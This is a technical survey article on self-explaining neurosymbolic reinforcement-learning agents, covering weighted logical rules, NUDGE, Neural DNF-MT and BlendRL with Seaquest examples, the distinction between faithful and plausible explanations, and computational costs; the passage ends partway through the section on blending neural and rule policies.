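# Self-explaining neurosymbolic agents: learned components, readable reasoning and the trade-offs between them

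## What a self-explaining neurosymbolic agent is

A neurosymbolic agent is a computer system that acts in an environment using neural networks, which learn from data, and explicit symbols such as rules, programs or plans, which people can read. It is self-explaining when the structure that produces its decisions also supplies the reasons it gives for them. Neural networks have become very good at choosing actions, but a person who wants to know why a network chose one usually finds only long lists of numbers. If part of the agent consists of rules, that person can read and perhaps correct them. However, these agents still contain networks, so the readable part does not explain all of their behaviour, and including it may reduce performance or require human labour.

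### Agents, policies and a submarine

In computer science, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its environment and chooses an action. The state is the situation at a given moment. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward, which the designer has defined to be higher when things go well. The agent's policy is the function that maps its observations to actions. Usually the policy gives a probability for every available action, written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for action $a$ in state $s$.

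Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy by trial and error, without being given the right action for each state. The training algorithm lets the agent act, adds up the rewards, and adjusts the policy so that actions followed by higher totals become more likely. Later rewards normally count for less. The total is then $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

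The Atari game Seaquest is a convenient running example. The player steers a submarine, collects divers, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and must surface before the oxygen runs out. The Farama Foundation's *Seaquest* page, which documents the version researchers use, lists 18 actions: doing nothing, firing, and moving in any of eight directions with or without firing. The agent receives each frame as 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values each, or 100,800 numbers. A shark is worth 20 points at first and a rescued diver 50. The player loses one diver for surfacing with fewer than six, and loses the submarine for failing to surface in time.

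This arrangement causes problems for ordinary neural agents. In *BlendRL*, Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) trained purely neural policies on Seaquest with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The resulting agents concentrated on shooting sharks and never refilled their oxygen, which Shindo and colleagues attributed to the penalty for surfacing with no divers aboard. Someone would have to watch the agents play to notice this failure, because the score alone would not reveal it.

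Later experiments also use Kangaroo, a game in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to rescue her child, according to the Farama Foundation's *Kangaroo* page. She can punch the monkeys that throw coconuts at her.

### Symbols and numbers

A Seaquest policy can use symbolic or subsymbolic processing to choose an action from the screen. Symbolic processing works with named things, while subsymbolic processing works with numbers, such as network weights and activations, that have no assigned human-readable meaning. Garcez and Lamb (2020), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, describe the difference as one of representation. In a localist representation, every concept has its own identifier, whereas in a distributed one, a concept is a vector of continuous values. For example, a localist Seaquest agent has a variable called "oxygen" that currently equals 10, but in a distributed agent any information about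 oxygen may be spread across thousands of activations.

Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano point out in *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of July 2026, that symbolic systems let a person trace each inference and add knowledge directly, but do not learn from raw images. Neural networks do learn from raw images and tolerate noise, but they need large training sets, and people cannot read the knowledge they contain. Both kinds of system are also fairly criticized as brittle. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, apply the word to symbolic systems that break down when information is incomplete. Garcez and Lamb report the same criticism of deep learning, because small adversarial changes to an input can mislead a network.

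One reason to combine neural and symbolic components is that they suit different tasks. Garcez and Lamb give the example of a network that adds two handwritten digits. Once somebody knows that the network computes addition, the addition can be done symbolically, which is exact and works for numbers of any size, but the network is still needed to read the handwriting. In Seaquest, "surface when the oxygen is low" fits in one line, but lining up with a moving shark takes fine adjustments that are very hard to write as rules.

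### One decision, shown two ways

Suppose the submarine is deep under water with its oxygen at 10 out of 100, and a diver floats above it. A neural policy takes in the pixels and returns a probability for each of eighteen actions, such as 0.71 for "up", 0.12 for "up and fire" and 0.06 for "left" (the numbers are invented, but the format is real). An observer can tell from these what the submarine will probably do and how strong the preference is, but not whether it is going up for air, to reach the diver or to get away from a shark.

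Shindo and colleagues also give example rules for the game, among them these two:

```
0.73  up(X) :- is_empty(Oxygen).
0.42  up(X) :- above(Diver, Agent).
```

The action is to the left of `:-` and its condition is to the right, so the first rule means "go up if the oxygen is empty". The number in front is a weight that training adjusts. `is_empty` and `above` are predicates, the logical symbols that stand for concepts. A valuation function for each predicate gives it a degree of truth between 0 and 1 in the current state. For `is_empty`, the function can be an S-shaped curve, $\mathrm{sigmoid}((x-a)/b)$, where $x$ is the oxygen level. With $a = 25$ and $b = -5$, which are also invented numbers, the predicate is 0.95 true at an oxygen level of 10 and about 0.001 true at a level of 60.

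Now the observer has two candidate reasons for the same movement and can see that air has more weight than the diver. The observer can also criticize the rules before anyone plays a game. The first rule ignores how many divers are aboard, although the player loses one by surfacing with fewer than six. With the numbers above, "empty" is not quite the right name, since the predicate is already half true at a level of 25. The observer still cannot learn from the rules why the first weight is 0.73 rather than 0.5, or how the oxygen level got from the screen into $x$.

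### Faithful and plausible explanations

An agent's decision trace records which concepts held and which rules or plan steps led to an action. In a self-explaining agent, the computation that chose the action produces this trace, and the explanation draws on it. ("Self-explanation" can also mean the reasons a language model gives when asked to account for its answer, which may have little to do with how it arrived at that answer.) A post hoc explanation comes afterwards, from a method that had no part in the decision. For a neural Seaquest policy, it might be a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the output, or a small decision tree fitted to imitate the network.

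Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against post hoc explanations. If an explanation matched the original model everywhere, it could replace the model. So it must be wrong somewhere, and a person looking at one decision may not know whether it is wrong there. An explanation can also reproduce the model's outputs by a different calculation. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in the data, a second model could imitate the first quite accurately using race. Race would then appear to be the reason for the first model's predictions, even though that model never used it. Heat maps are also incomplete, because they leave out what the network does with the region they highlight. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse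 flute" look essentially the same on the same picture of a dog.

The general distinction behind these cases is between plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them that an answer was wrong, but every explanation would be unfaithful. So neither users' approval nor their improved performance shows that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who takes a model's stated reasons at face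 value.

Rudin recommends using models that are interpretable to begin with, whose explanations are faithful to what they compute. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to check. They cite attention mechanisms, parts of a network that weight its inputs, which researchers treated as built-in explanations until later tests cast doubt on that interpretation.

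For neurosymbolic agents, the disagreement is about how much of the agent the explanation covers. If the two rules above really compute the action, then "up, because the oxygen is low" is a faithful account of that step, but it does not cover the step before. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) describe the same limit in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. Such an explanation gives a true account of the symbolic reasoning, but does not explain how the network arrived at the symbols used in it. They would typically call a neurosymbolic model interpretable by design when its symbolic reasoning is of bounded complexity and its neural and symbolic parts attach the same meanings to the symbols. The second condition is harder to verify, and Jacovi and Goldberg's warning applies fully to it.

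### Simulatability

A faithful explanation can still be useless if it is too long for a person to follow. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives a strict test, under which a model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation needed to produce the output. The two Seaquest rules pass this test, but a network that takes in 100,800 numbers per frame fails it.

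The test depends on size, though, so being symbolic is not enough to pass it. Lipton argues that unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The size of a tree can mean either the whole tree or the path followed for one decision. A tree may have thousands of branches while each decision follows only one short path, so a person could work out each action by hand without grasping the policy as a whole. *Symbols and Neurons* adds that the form of the logic, the names and the grouping all affect whether people understand a set of rules.

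Researchers now use "simulatability" in two ways. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps to Lipton's sense and limits the depth of its decision trees accordingly. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses the word for how much an explanation helps someone predict a model's outputs. A good post hoc explanation could score well in this second sense even if no one could compute the model by hand.

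Evidence from court records does not settle whether keeping an agent's policy this small makes it worse. Rudin calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, citing a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes. It predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts that takes more than 130 factors. But the argument is strongest for data that arrive as meaningful features, such as age. An agent playing Seaquest receives pixels, and something has to turn them into oxygen levels and divers before a short rule can use them.

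### Where the idea comes from

Programs that could explain their conclusions predate the current interest in neural networks. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, could show which rules had led to a diagnosis. But showing the rules was not always enough, and in 1993 William Swartout and Johanna Moore called for more sophisticated explanation facilities.

Neural-symbolic computing developed separately, as an attempt to establish provable correspondences between networks and logic. Looking back on two decades of this work, Garcez and Lamb compare translating rules into a network's weights or training objective to compiling, and extracting rules from the trained network to decompiling. They use "neurosymbolic" as a single word to mark that the field had matured.

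In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) asked for agents that can do more than give a reason for a single answer. Their example is a military robot that plans a mission, carries it out, and then answers questions in a debriefing. "Explainable agency" has four requirements. The agent must explain the choices it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered. It must report what it did, at whatever level of detail people need. It must explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted. Finally, it must put all this in terms of familiar beliefs, goals and activities. To do so, it needs a suitable vocabulary, a memory of past decisions, and a way of searching that memory to answer questions. Langley and colleagues knew of no system that met all four requirements. Two weighted rules for a submarine don't meet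 them either, because they explain only the present move and keep no record of earlier ones.

How much of neurosymbolic research deals with explanation at all? The usual figure is 28%, and it comes from Colelough and Regli (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024*. They searched five databases for work published from 2020 to 2024 and found 1,428 papers. Removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts left 392, of which 167 had public code, and a full reading removed nine more. Of the remaining 158 papers, 44 fell under "Explainability and Trustworthiness", against 99 under "Learning and Inference". (The review's abstract gives 167 as the number of papers analysed, but the percentages only work out with 158.)

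The 28% figure may be too high or too low, because the code requirement removed more than half of the candidates, and papers on explanation may be more or less likely than others to publish code. The category is also very broad. It includes a system for writing factually accurate summaries and a test of whether AI understands *New Yorker* cartoons, so the share of papers about agents explaining their own actions is probably much lower. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, still cite the figure as a sign that explainability is significantly underexplored. But there is plenty of work in absolute terms, since Stan and colleagues found 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025 that use symbols to explain or constrain deep networks. Few of those studies involved human subjects, so it is unclear how many of the explanations people can use.

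### Three places where an agent can stay opaque

An agent with short, readable rules can still be opaque in the concepts it uses, how it chooses among its rules, and how it carries out its actions.

If a neural network decides whether the oxygen is low, people can read the rule that uses its answer but can't see how the network reached it. Scaraggi and colleagues connect this to the symbol grounding problem, the long-standing difficulty of tying abstract symbols to the numerical data that networks process. An agent can also learn the wrong meaning for a concept and still act correctly, a failure that researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

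The choice among rules also depends on learned weights. When oxygen is low and a diver is overhead, both Seaquest rules apply, and the weights determine how much each contributes. A person can easily compare 0.73 with 0.42, but when dozens of rules are partly true at once, the outcome depends on a sum that nobody can do at a glance. The weights also reflect what worked in training without indicating why it worked. Some agents go further and use a neural network to select which part of the system takes control.

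When a rule determines what an agent does and a neural network determines how, the execution is opaque. For the game Kangaroo, Shindo and colleagues trained an agent with a rule that favours its neural policy whenever a monkey is close. The trace explains the handover to that policy, but not why the kangaroo then punched instead of stepping back.

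## Choosing actions with logical rules trained by gradient descent

Gradient descent trains a system by adjusting its numbers in small steps that improve a score. An ordinary logical rule, such as "go up if the oxygen is low", has no numbers to adjust, because it is either in the policy or not. Rule-learning agents therefore let every condition be partly true and give every rule a weight. The probability of each action then changes smoothly with the weights, so the methods that train neural networks can train the rules too. This section assumes for now that the agent receives a list of objects with their positions and that people have written the valuation functions, although the agent in *GRAIL* (2026) learns those functions.

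### From objects to an action

The calculation below follows *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023), which describes an agent named NUDGE. It starts from ground atoms, which are predicates applied to particular objects, such as `above(diver1, agent)`. The valuation functions give each atom a degree of truth, and these values form a list called the valuation vector. Atoms that stand for actions start at 0, because the agent has not yet derived any reason to act.

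Next comes differentiable forward reasoning. It is "forward" because it goes from facts to conclusions, and "differentiable" because every step is smooth arithmetic. Take this rule for the submarine, in which all the numbers are invented:

```
0.7  up(X) :- low(Oxygen), deep(Agent).
```

Suppose `low` is 0.9 true and `deep` is 0.8 true. The reasoner replaces "and" with multiplication, so the body of the rule is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 true. The rule's weight is 0.7, so its support for going up is 0.7 × 0.72 = 0.504.

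If a rule mentions "a diver" and there are three on the screen, the reasoner calculates the product for each diver and combines the results with a soft version of "or":

$$\mathrm{softor}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \gamma \log \sum_i \exp(x_i/\gamma)$$

With a small $\gamma$, this is close to the largest of the values. (This $\gamma$ is a smoothing parameter, not the discount on later rewards.) The reasoner can repeat the whole procedure several times, which matters when one rule's conclusion is a condition in another.

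The weight of 0.7 is the rule's share of the total weight in its slot. The designer fixes the number of slots in the policy, and the weights of all the candidate rules in each slot add up to 1. In the example, the other candidates have the remaining 0.3, and the sum comes to 0.504 only if their bodies are false. Delfosse and colleagues print five rules for the game GetOut, in which the agent fetches a key and walks to a door while avoiding an enemy. The rules' weights range from 0.291 to 0.574. Three are below 0.5, so in those slots the other candidates together have more weight than the rule shown.

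Finally, NUDGE turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. With four actions and scores of 0.504 for "up", 0.1 for "fire" and 0 for the other two, "up" gets a probability of 0.35. Applied exactly as written, this formula can never strongly favor one action, because even a score of 1 against three zeros gives a probability of only 0.48.

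*Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Luo, 2019), which NUDGE builds on, used a different conversion. If the scores add up to less than 1, the agent shares the missing amount equally among the actions. Otherwise, it divides each score by the total. The same four scores then give "up" a probability of 0.60. Jiang and Luo found this conversion crucial for getting readable rules. Under ordinary normalization, an action only has to score higher than the others, so training can stop with many weights at middling values. Under their scheme, the agent acts partly at random whenever the scores total less than 1, and training has to push the useful weights towards 1 to remove that randomness.

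### Learning the weights

NUDGE trains its weights with an actor-critic method. The actor is the rule policy. The critic is a neural network that estimates $v(s)$, the total reward the agent can expect from state $s$. After each action, the algorithm checks whether things turned out better than the critic had predicted:

$$\delta = r + \gamma\, v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount again. It then changes the weights $W$ by an amount proportional to

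$$\delta \, \nabla_W \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. If the submarine went up, a positive $\delta$ changes the weights to make going up more likely, and a negative $\delta$ changes them to make it less likely.

Inside a slot, raising a rule's parameter changes the slot's score at a rate equal to the rule's weight times the difference between its own truth and the slot's average. For the rule above, that is 0.7 × (0.72 − 0.504), or about 0.15. A candidate whose body was false has a negative rate, so it loses weight when going up turned out well. Rules therefore gain weight by being true when the action they support turns out well. That judgement comes partly from the critic, a neural network that nobody can read and that is not part of the finished policy.

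*Boosting deep Reinforcement Learning using pretraining with Logical Options* (2026) applies the same reasoner to weighted meta-rules in agents for Atari games. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) also uses it, but without rewards, adjusting the weights to make an expert's recorded actions as probable as possible.

### Which condition mattered

Since the score is a smooth function of the atoms, one can also compute how much it would change if an atom became slightly truer. In the example, the rate of change is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for `low` and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for `deep`. Delfosse and colleagues use these gradients as explanations. In one GetOut state where the agent walked right, the atoms with large gradients included, as one would hope, "the agent does not have the key" and "the key is to the right of the agent".

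They ran the same analysis on a neural agent in the same state. Its top inputs were the key's horizontal position (1.22), the key's horizontal velocity (1.21), the enemy's vertical velocity (1.10) and the door's horizontal position (0.77). The agent's own position was not among them, although choosing "right" makes little sense without it. The comparison covers only one state, so it is more an illustration than a test.

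Even exact gradients also need careful interpretation. In the example, `deep` was the less true of the two conditions but got the larger gradient, because raising it would increase the product more. If both conditions are completely false, both gradients are zero, so the method can't explain why the submarine didn't surface. Multiplying each gradient by the atom's own truth gives 0.504 for both conditions, which is arguably closer to what people mean by a reason. Both measures describe the formula correctly, so someone still has to choose which one to use as the explanation.

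### Where the rules come from

Training the weights requires a list of candidate rules. Jiang and Luo generated theirs from templates, following differentiable inductive logic programming, a method that Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette published in 2018 for learning rules from labelled examples. A template sets how many arguments a predicate takes, how many extra variables the body may use, and whether the body may contain invented predicates, new symbols that the system defines itself. The program then generates every rule that fits the template and learns weights for all of them.

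Jiang and Luo tested this on three tasks with four toy blocks and on a five-by-five grid with a cliff along one edge. An agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.02 for each step before then. In the task of spreading a tower of blocks over the floor, the rules scored 0.937 and a small neural network scored 0.940, the best possible. With seven blocks and no retraining, the rules scored 0.868 out of a possible 0.880, but the network dropped to −0.980 and never finished. This test put the network at a disadvantage, because it had a separate input for every block and the inputs for blocks five to seven had never been active in training. But the network also fell to −0.980 in the stacking task when only two of the original four blocks had changed places, so it had evidently memorized a sequence of moves.

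The network generalized better than the rules in a version of the grid where wind sometimes blew the agent downwards. It scored higher from all three new starting positions, for instance 0.836 to 0.726 from the top left, probably because the wind had pushed the agent through more of the grid during training. The rules did better again on larger grids.

These are the rules that the agent learned for stacking blocks into one column:

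```
0.964  pred1(X,Y) :- on(X,Z), top(Y).
0.970  pred2(X)   :- on(X,Y), isFloor(Y).
0.923  pred4(X,Y) :- pred2(X), pred1(Y,X).
0.960  pred3(X)   :- on(X,Y), pred1(Y,X).
0.903  move(X,Y)  :- pred3(Y), pred4(X,Y).
```

A patient reader can work out that `pred3` means "the top of a column at least two blocks high" and that the policy moves free blocks from the floor onto such a column. Jiang and Luo could find no meaningful interpretation for `pred1`, but they could see a flaw in the policy, which specifies no action when every block is on the floor. Training starts in that position, so the agent has to begin with random moves.

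Templates become impractical in richer games because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of entities and relations. NUDGE narrows the search using a neural network that can already play. It starts from very general rules, such as "jump if there is an enemy", and makes each one more specific by adding a condition. It scores each new rule by how closely a policy consisting of that rule alone agrees with the network's action probabilities over a set of recorded states. It divides this score by how often the rule's conditions hold, so that vague rules don't rank highly just because they nearly always apply. The search keeps the best few rules, extends them again, and passes the final set to the weight training described above. People still choose the predicates and declare which of them may appear in a rule.

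The smallest version of this search gave NUDGE 5 rules for GetOut, 6 for 3Fishes (eat the smaller fish, dodge the bigger one) and 8 for Loot (open chests with matching keys). Agents with unguided rules did worse, even with 30 rules for 3Fishes and 40 for Loot. Compared with a neural agent trained with PPO, NUDGE scored higher on 3Fishes, varied less on GetOut and learned faster on Loot. Delfosse and colleagues also report that NUDGE scored higher than a neural agent on the Atari game Asterix and about the same on Freeway, but an expert supplied the rules for these games and NUDGE learned only the weights.

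The weights matter a great deal. When Delfosse and colleagues kept the same rules but set every weight to 1, the score on Loot fell from 5.66 to 0.51, slightly below the 0.57 of random play. Someone who read the rules without their weights would have a poor idea of how the agent plays.

NUDGE also outscored the neural agent on modified versions of the games. In a larger GetOut world with five enemies, NUDGE scored 3.60 and the neural agent −20.88. In a version of 3Fishes where a fish's colour, not its size, determines whether it can be eaten, a person replaced "is bigger" with "has the same colour" in the rules, and NUDGE scored 3.26 against −0.37. The neural agent received no comparable help, so this result is evidence that people can edit the rules, but only weak evidence about generalization. On a harder version of Loot, NUDGE scored 9.2 and the neural agent 8.4, but scores varied too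 much between runs for the difference to mean much.

Readable rules can still have misleading names. Delfosse and colleagues gave the action predicates names such as `right_to_eat` for clarity. As printed, `right_to_eat` applies when the agent is bigger than a fish on its left, so it moves the agent away from the fish it could eat. Another rule, `up_to_eat`, applies when the other fish is bigger. Either the printed rules contain mistakes or the names describe purposes that the rules don't serve. A reader can at least notice this mismatch, which would be much harder with a neural network.

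### Rules without templates

It is possible to avoid listing candidate rules at all. Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Logic Machines*, put the weights on predicates instead of rules and reported much better scaling. Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, went further towards an ordinary network. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, an "or" of several "ands", and their network has one layer of each. Truth runs from −1 (false) to 1 (true), and each node computes

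$$\hat y = \tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + \beta\Big), \qquad \beta = \delta\Big(\max_i |w_i| - \sum_i |w_i|\Big)$$

The parameter $\delta$ sets the type of node and is unrelated to the critic's error above. At $\delta = 1$, the node acts as an "and". With two inputs and both weights at 6, the bias $\beta$ is −6, so two true inputs give 12 − 6 = 6, which is true, while one true and one false input give −6, which is false. At $\delta = -1$, the bias becomes +6 and one true input is enough, so the node acts as an "or". A weight of −6 means "not", and a weight of 0 means the node ignores the input. Training begins with $\delta$ close to 0 because the network may not learn any rules if $\delta$ starts at full strength.

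After training, a program removes connections that make no difference and rounds the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6. The rounded network translates directly into rules. For a deterministic policy, the result is a program in answer set programming, a standard logic language. For a policy that needs to randomize, the program rounds only the "and" layer and writes the action probabilities into ProbLog, a logic language with probabilities. In a short corridor where one cell reverses the controls, the whole extracted policy is:

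```
action(left)  :- in_s_1.
action(right) :- not in_s_1.
```

If the agent sees only the walls, it can't tell which cell it is in, so the best policy picks a direction at random with suitable probabilities. The table gives average returns (higher is better) for these two versions of the short corridor and for five other tasks.

| Task | Ordinary network | Rule network | Extracted program |
|---|---|---|---|
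| Short corridor, position visible | −3.000 | −3.000 | −3.000 |
| Short corridor, walls only | −9.342 | −9.336 | −9.607 |
| Five-cell corridor, walls only | −14.304 | −14.212 | −15.358 |
| Eleven-cell corridor, walls only | −17.625 | −17.433 | −17.361 |
| Blackjack | −0.057 | −0.068 | −0.099 |
| Taxi | 7.550 | 7.424 | 7.604 |
| Door Corridor | −8.000 | −8.000 | −8.000 |

Extraction did not reduce performance in the easy deterministic tasks, but it did in several of the others. In Blackjack, the share of hands won fell from 42.2% to 40.8%, and the share of situations in which the policy disagreed with a textbook strategy rose from 20% to 28%. In Taxi, two of the ten extracted policies sometimes failed to deliver the passenger within 200 steps, although the average result was good. Taxi was difficult before extraction too. Baugh and colleagues found no settings that trained the rule network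 on it directly, so they trained an ordinary network and had the rule network copy it. In Door Corridor, where the agent opens three doors on its way to a goal, the perfect score covers only 25 of 32 training runs, because six never reached the end and one produced a network that failed after rounding.

In the run that failed at the rounding stage, Baugh and colleagues found that one action depended on three conditions with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33, so the weakest could not trigger it alone. Rounding set all three weights to 6, so any one condition was enough, and the program then recommended two actions at once. Baugh, Perreault and Baugh (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, traced part of this kind of loss to single nodes that encode several nested rules. They found that splitting those nodes brought the extracted rules closer to the original network,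 but they tested this on classification, not on agents.

For deterministic policies, a person can also edit the program and load it back into the network. In one variant of Door Corridor, the agent had to operate the goal like a door instead of walking into it. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed, but an agent using the edited rules finished in the fewest possible steps without retraining. Editing the rules is difficult because their conditions are unnamed outputs of a neural encoder, as in the new rule `action(toggle) :- a_1, not a_3, a_12`. The editor first needs the separate definitions of these conditions that the extraction software works out from the grid cells.

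Short programs like these are also not typical. The extracted Blackjack policy has 37 ordinary rules and 201 probabilistic ones, and each of the probabilistic rules shown has more than thirty conditions. By Lipton's standard of simulatability, this policy seems to offer a person little advantage over the network.

### Evolving the rules

All the methods described so far need the policy to be differentiable during training. *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael, 2026) removes that requirement by evolving the rules. Its "policies" are sets of rules that classify pictures rather than act in an environment, so the paper tests the learning method but not yet an agent.

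Each input consisted of eight handwritten digits, where a 1 meant a true statement and a 2 a false one. A hidden set of rules assigned the input one of two labels. The system began with no rules and an untrained network. In each generation it produced offspring that copied the parent's rules, added a random rule, or added a version of the latest rule with one condition removed. Later rules overrode earlier ones, so the system could correct an old rule without deleting it. After brief training, the algorithm usually picked the next generation's parent from the offspring that had improved most.

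The network learns through abduction, which is reasoning backwards from a result to its possible causes. Given the correct label and the current rules, the symbolic part lists the combinations of true and false statements that would lead to that label. Training then makes the network more likely to read the digits as one of those combinations, without passing any gradient through the rules.

Across 150 runs with 30 hidden rule sets, the median system classified about 99% of test cases correctly by the end. Some runs got stuck for a while. If a new rule required several statements all to be true, the network could learn to read every digit as a 1, so that the rule always fired and was right whenever its label happened to be correct. One run stayed in this state from generation 3 to generation 21 and passed 99% only at generation 74. The method also needed considerably more computation than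 an ordinary network, because evolution trained a new population in every generation, while the ordinary network reached a median above 98% after a single training run of 100 passes through the data. Thoma and colleagues describe the extra computation as a trade-off for interpretability.

### What the logic costs to compute

With $n$ objects, a predicate that takes $k$ arguments has $n^k$ ground atoms. Ten objects give 10 atoms for "is a shark", 100 for "is left of" and 1,000 for a three-way relation such as "is between". A rule with three free variables likewise has up to 1,000 versions to check. NUDGE stores these versions in advance as large tables of indices and processes them in parallel on a graphics processor. This makes the reasoning fast but uses memory for every combination, including the irrelevant ones.

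Forward reasoning takes much less computation than calculating exact probabilities. Suppose "up" follows from A and B, and also from A and C, where A has a probability of 0.9 and B and C each have 0.8, all independent. Each rule's body comes to 0.72, and a soft "or" that approximates the maximum also gives about 0.72. The true probability that at least one rule applies is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.864, which accounts for both rules sharing A. The general procedure, weighted model counting, adds up the probabilities of all combinations of true and false atoms under which the conclusion holds, and 30 atoms already have about a billion possible combinations.

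Marra and colleagues point out that exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Software can compile the rules once into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications. Each later query is then quick to compute, but the circuit may be exponentially large.

Baugh and colleagues found that their extracted programs ran more slowly than the rule network. The network played a hand of Blackjack in about half a millisecond, while the extracted ProbLog program took 2.2 seconds. In Taxi, the ProbLog program had not finished one episode after 30 minutes. They therefore scored the rounded network instead of the program, after checking that the two gave the same action probabilities to three decimal places. The deterministic Door Corridor programs were only about seven times slower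 than the network.

Marra and colleagues reject the general claim that symbolic methods cannot scale, and list several workarounds. Some algorithms use a sample of the possible explanations. Others keep upper and lower bounds on the answer and tighten them until time runs out, so the user knows how wrong the result could be. KLay speeds up evaluation by rearranging arithmetic circuits to run in parallel on graphics processors, but it doesn't make a huge circuit any smaller. A-NeSI trains a neural network to predict the results of inference. This is fast, but if such a network's prediction selects an action, the rules no longer produce the decision and a trace through them no longer explains it faithfully.

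The reasoner also need not be differentiable, even when the network that feeds it learns by gradient descent. In EM-NeSy, the reasoner uses the network's guesses about the symbols and the known correct result to calculate how probable each reading of the symbols is. These posterior probabilities become the network's training targets. Any reasoner that can calculate them can be used, and if they are exact, the network receives the same gradient as it would from differentiating through the logic. DPNL gets a similar benefit from a search that explores only as many combinations as it needs. How much computation either method saves depends on the problem, since an approximate posterior changes what the network learns and a search can still be long.

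## Dividing control between rules and neural networks

The rule-learning agents described so far did well when the right move followed from a few relations between objects, such as which side of the agent a key is on. Aiming and dodging are harder because the right action depends on exact distances and speeds and can change within a few frames. Researchers have therefore given neural networks part of the control. Each action can depend on both the rules and a network, or the rules can determine which network acts or only influence how a network learns. These arrangements differ widely in how much of the agent's behaviour the rules explain.

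### Why aiming resists rules

To hit a shark in Seaquest, the submarine has to reach the shark's depth, face it and fire. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 rules that NUDGE uses to play the game. Only six concern surfacing or reaching divers, and the other ten are for aiming, firing and dodging. One rule fires to the left if the submarine faces left and a visible enemy is on that side at the same depth. When a visible enemy is both close and at the same depth, one rule sends the submarine up and another sends it down.

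These two dodging rules have identical conditions, so the agent can't use them to choose a direction. If a shark is close, at the same depth and on the left, all three rules can apply at once. The best choice then depends on the shark's speed and the available room, which these predicates don't include.

Adding more precise conditions soon makes the policy unreadable. Emunds and colleagues show a decision tree that another method produced for Pong, a simple table tennis game. It has dozens of numerical tests, such as whether the ball's height minus the opponent's previous height is at most −0.41. One test leads to "right" whether the condition is true or false.

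In their own runs, NUDGE scored 47 in Seaquest, apparently with the 16 rules, while a neural agent trained with PPO scored 915. Shindo and colleagues had earlier reported a similar score of 64 for NUDGE, but that result is weaker evidence about rules in general because they gave NUDGE the same rules as their own agent and had deliberately left out shooting.

### Blending two policies

BlendRL, the agent of Shindo and colleagues, runs a neural policy and a rule policy side by side and mixes their action probabilities:

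$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta\,\pi_{\text{neural}}(a \mid x) + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{logic}}(a \mid z)$$

Here $x$ is the last few frames of the game and $z$ is the list of objects in them. The blending weight $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the network's share of control. The agent recomputes it in every state, and PPO trains the network, the rule weights and the blending module together.

The blending module can be another neural network or a second set of weighted rules. For Kangaroo, training produced three blending rules. Two favour the neural policy, one when a monkey is close (weight 0.78) and one when a coconut is close (0.51). The third favours the logic policy when nothing is around the player (0.11).

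The module multiplies the truth of each condition by the rule's weight and compares the results for the two policies. Suppose "a monkey is close" is 0.9 true, "nothing is around" is 0.1 true and there is no coconut. The products are 0.70 for the network and 0.01 for the rules. If $\beta$ is the network's share of the total, it is 0.98.

A reader can find possible problems in such rules. In one set for Seaquest, the rule that gives the network control when an enemy is close has a weight of 0.98, but the rule that gives the logic policy control when oxygen is low has a weight of only 0.02. With a shark nearby and little oxygen left, the network would probably stay in control, and neural policies for this game have ignored oxygen before. The trace can also mislead if its concepts are defined incorrectly. As printed, the function for "close by" rises with distance, the opposite of what its name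 suggests.

A language model, GPT-4o, wrote the rules, but its instructions already contained them in English, for example that the neural agent should take over if a shark or missile is close. People therefore decided how to divide control, and training only adjusted the weights.

Training could still push $\beta$ to 0 or 1 everywhere and leave one policy unused. To prevent this, Shindo and colleagues add a small bonus for the entropy of the blend:

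$$H(\beta) = -\beta \log \beta - (1-\beta)\log(1-\beta)$$

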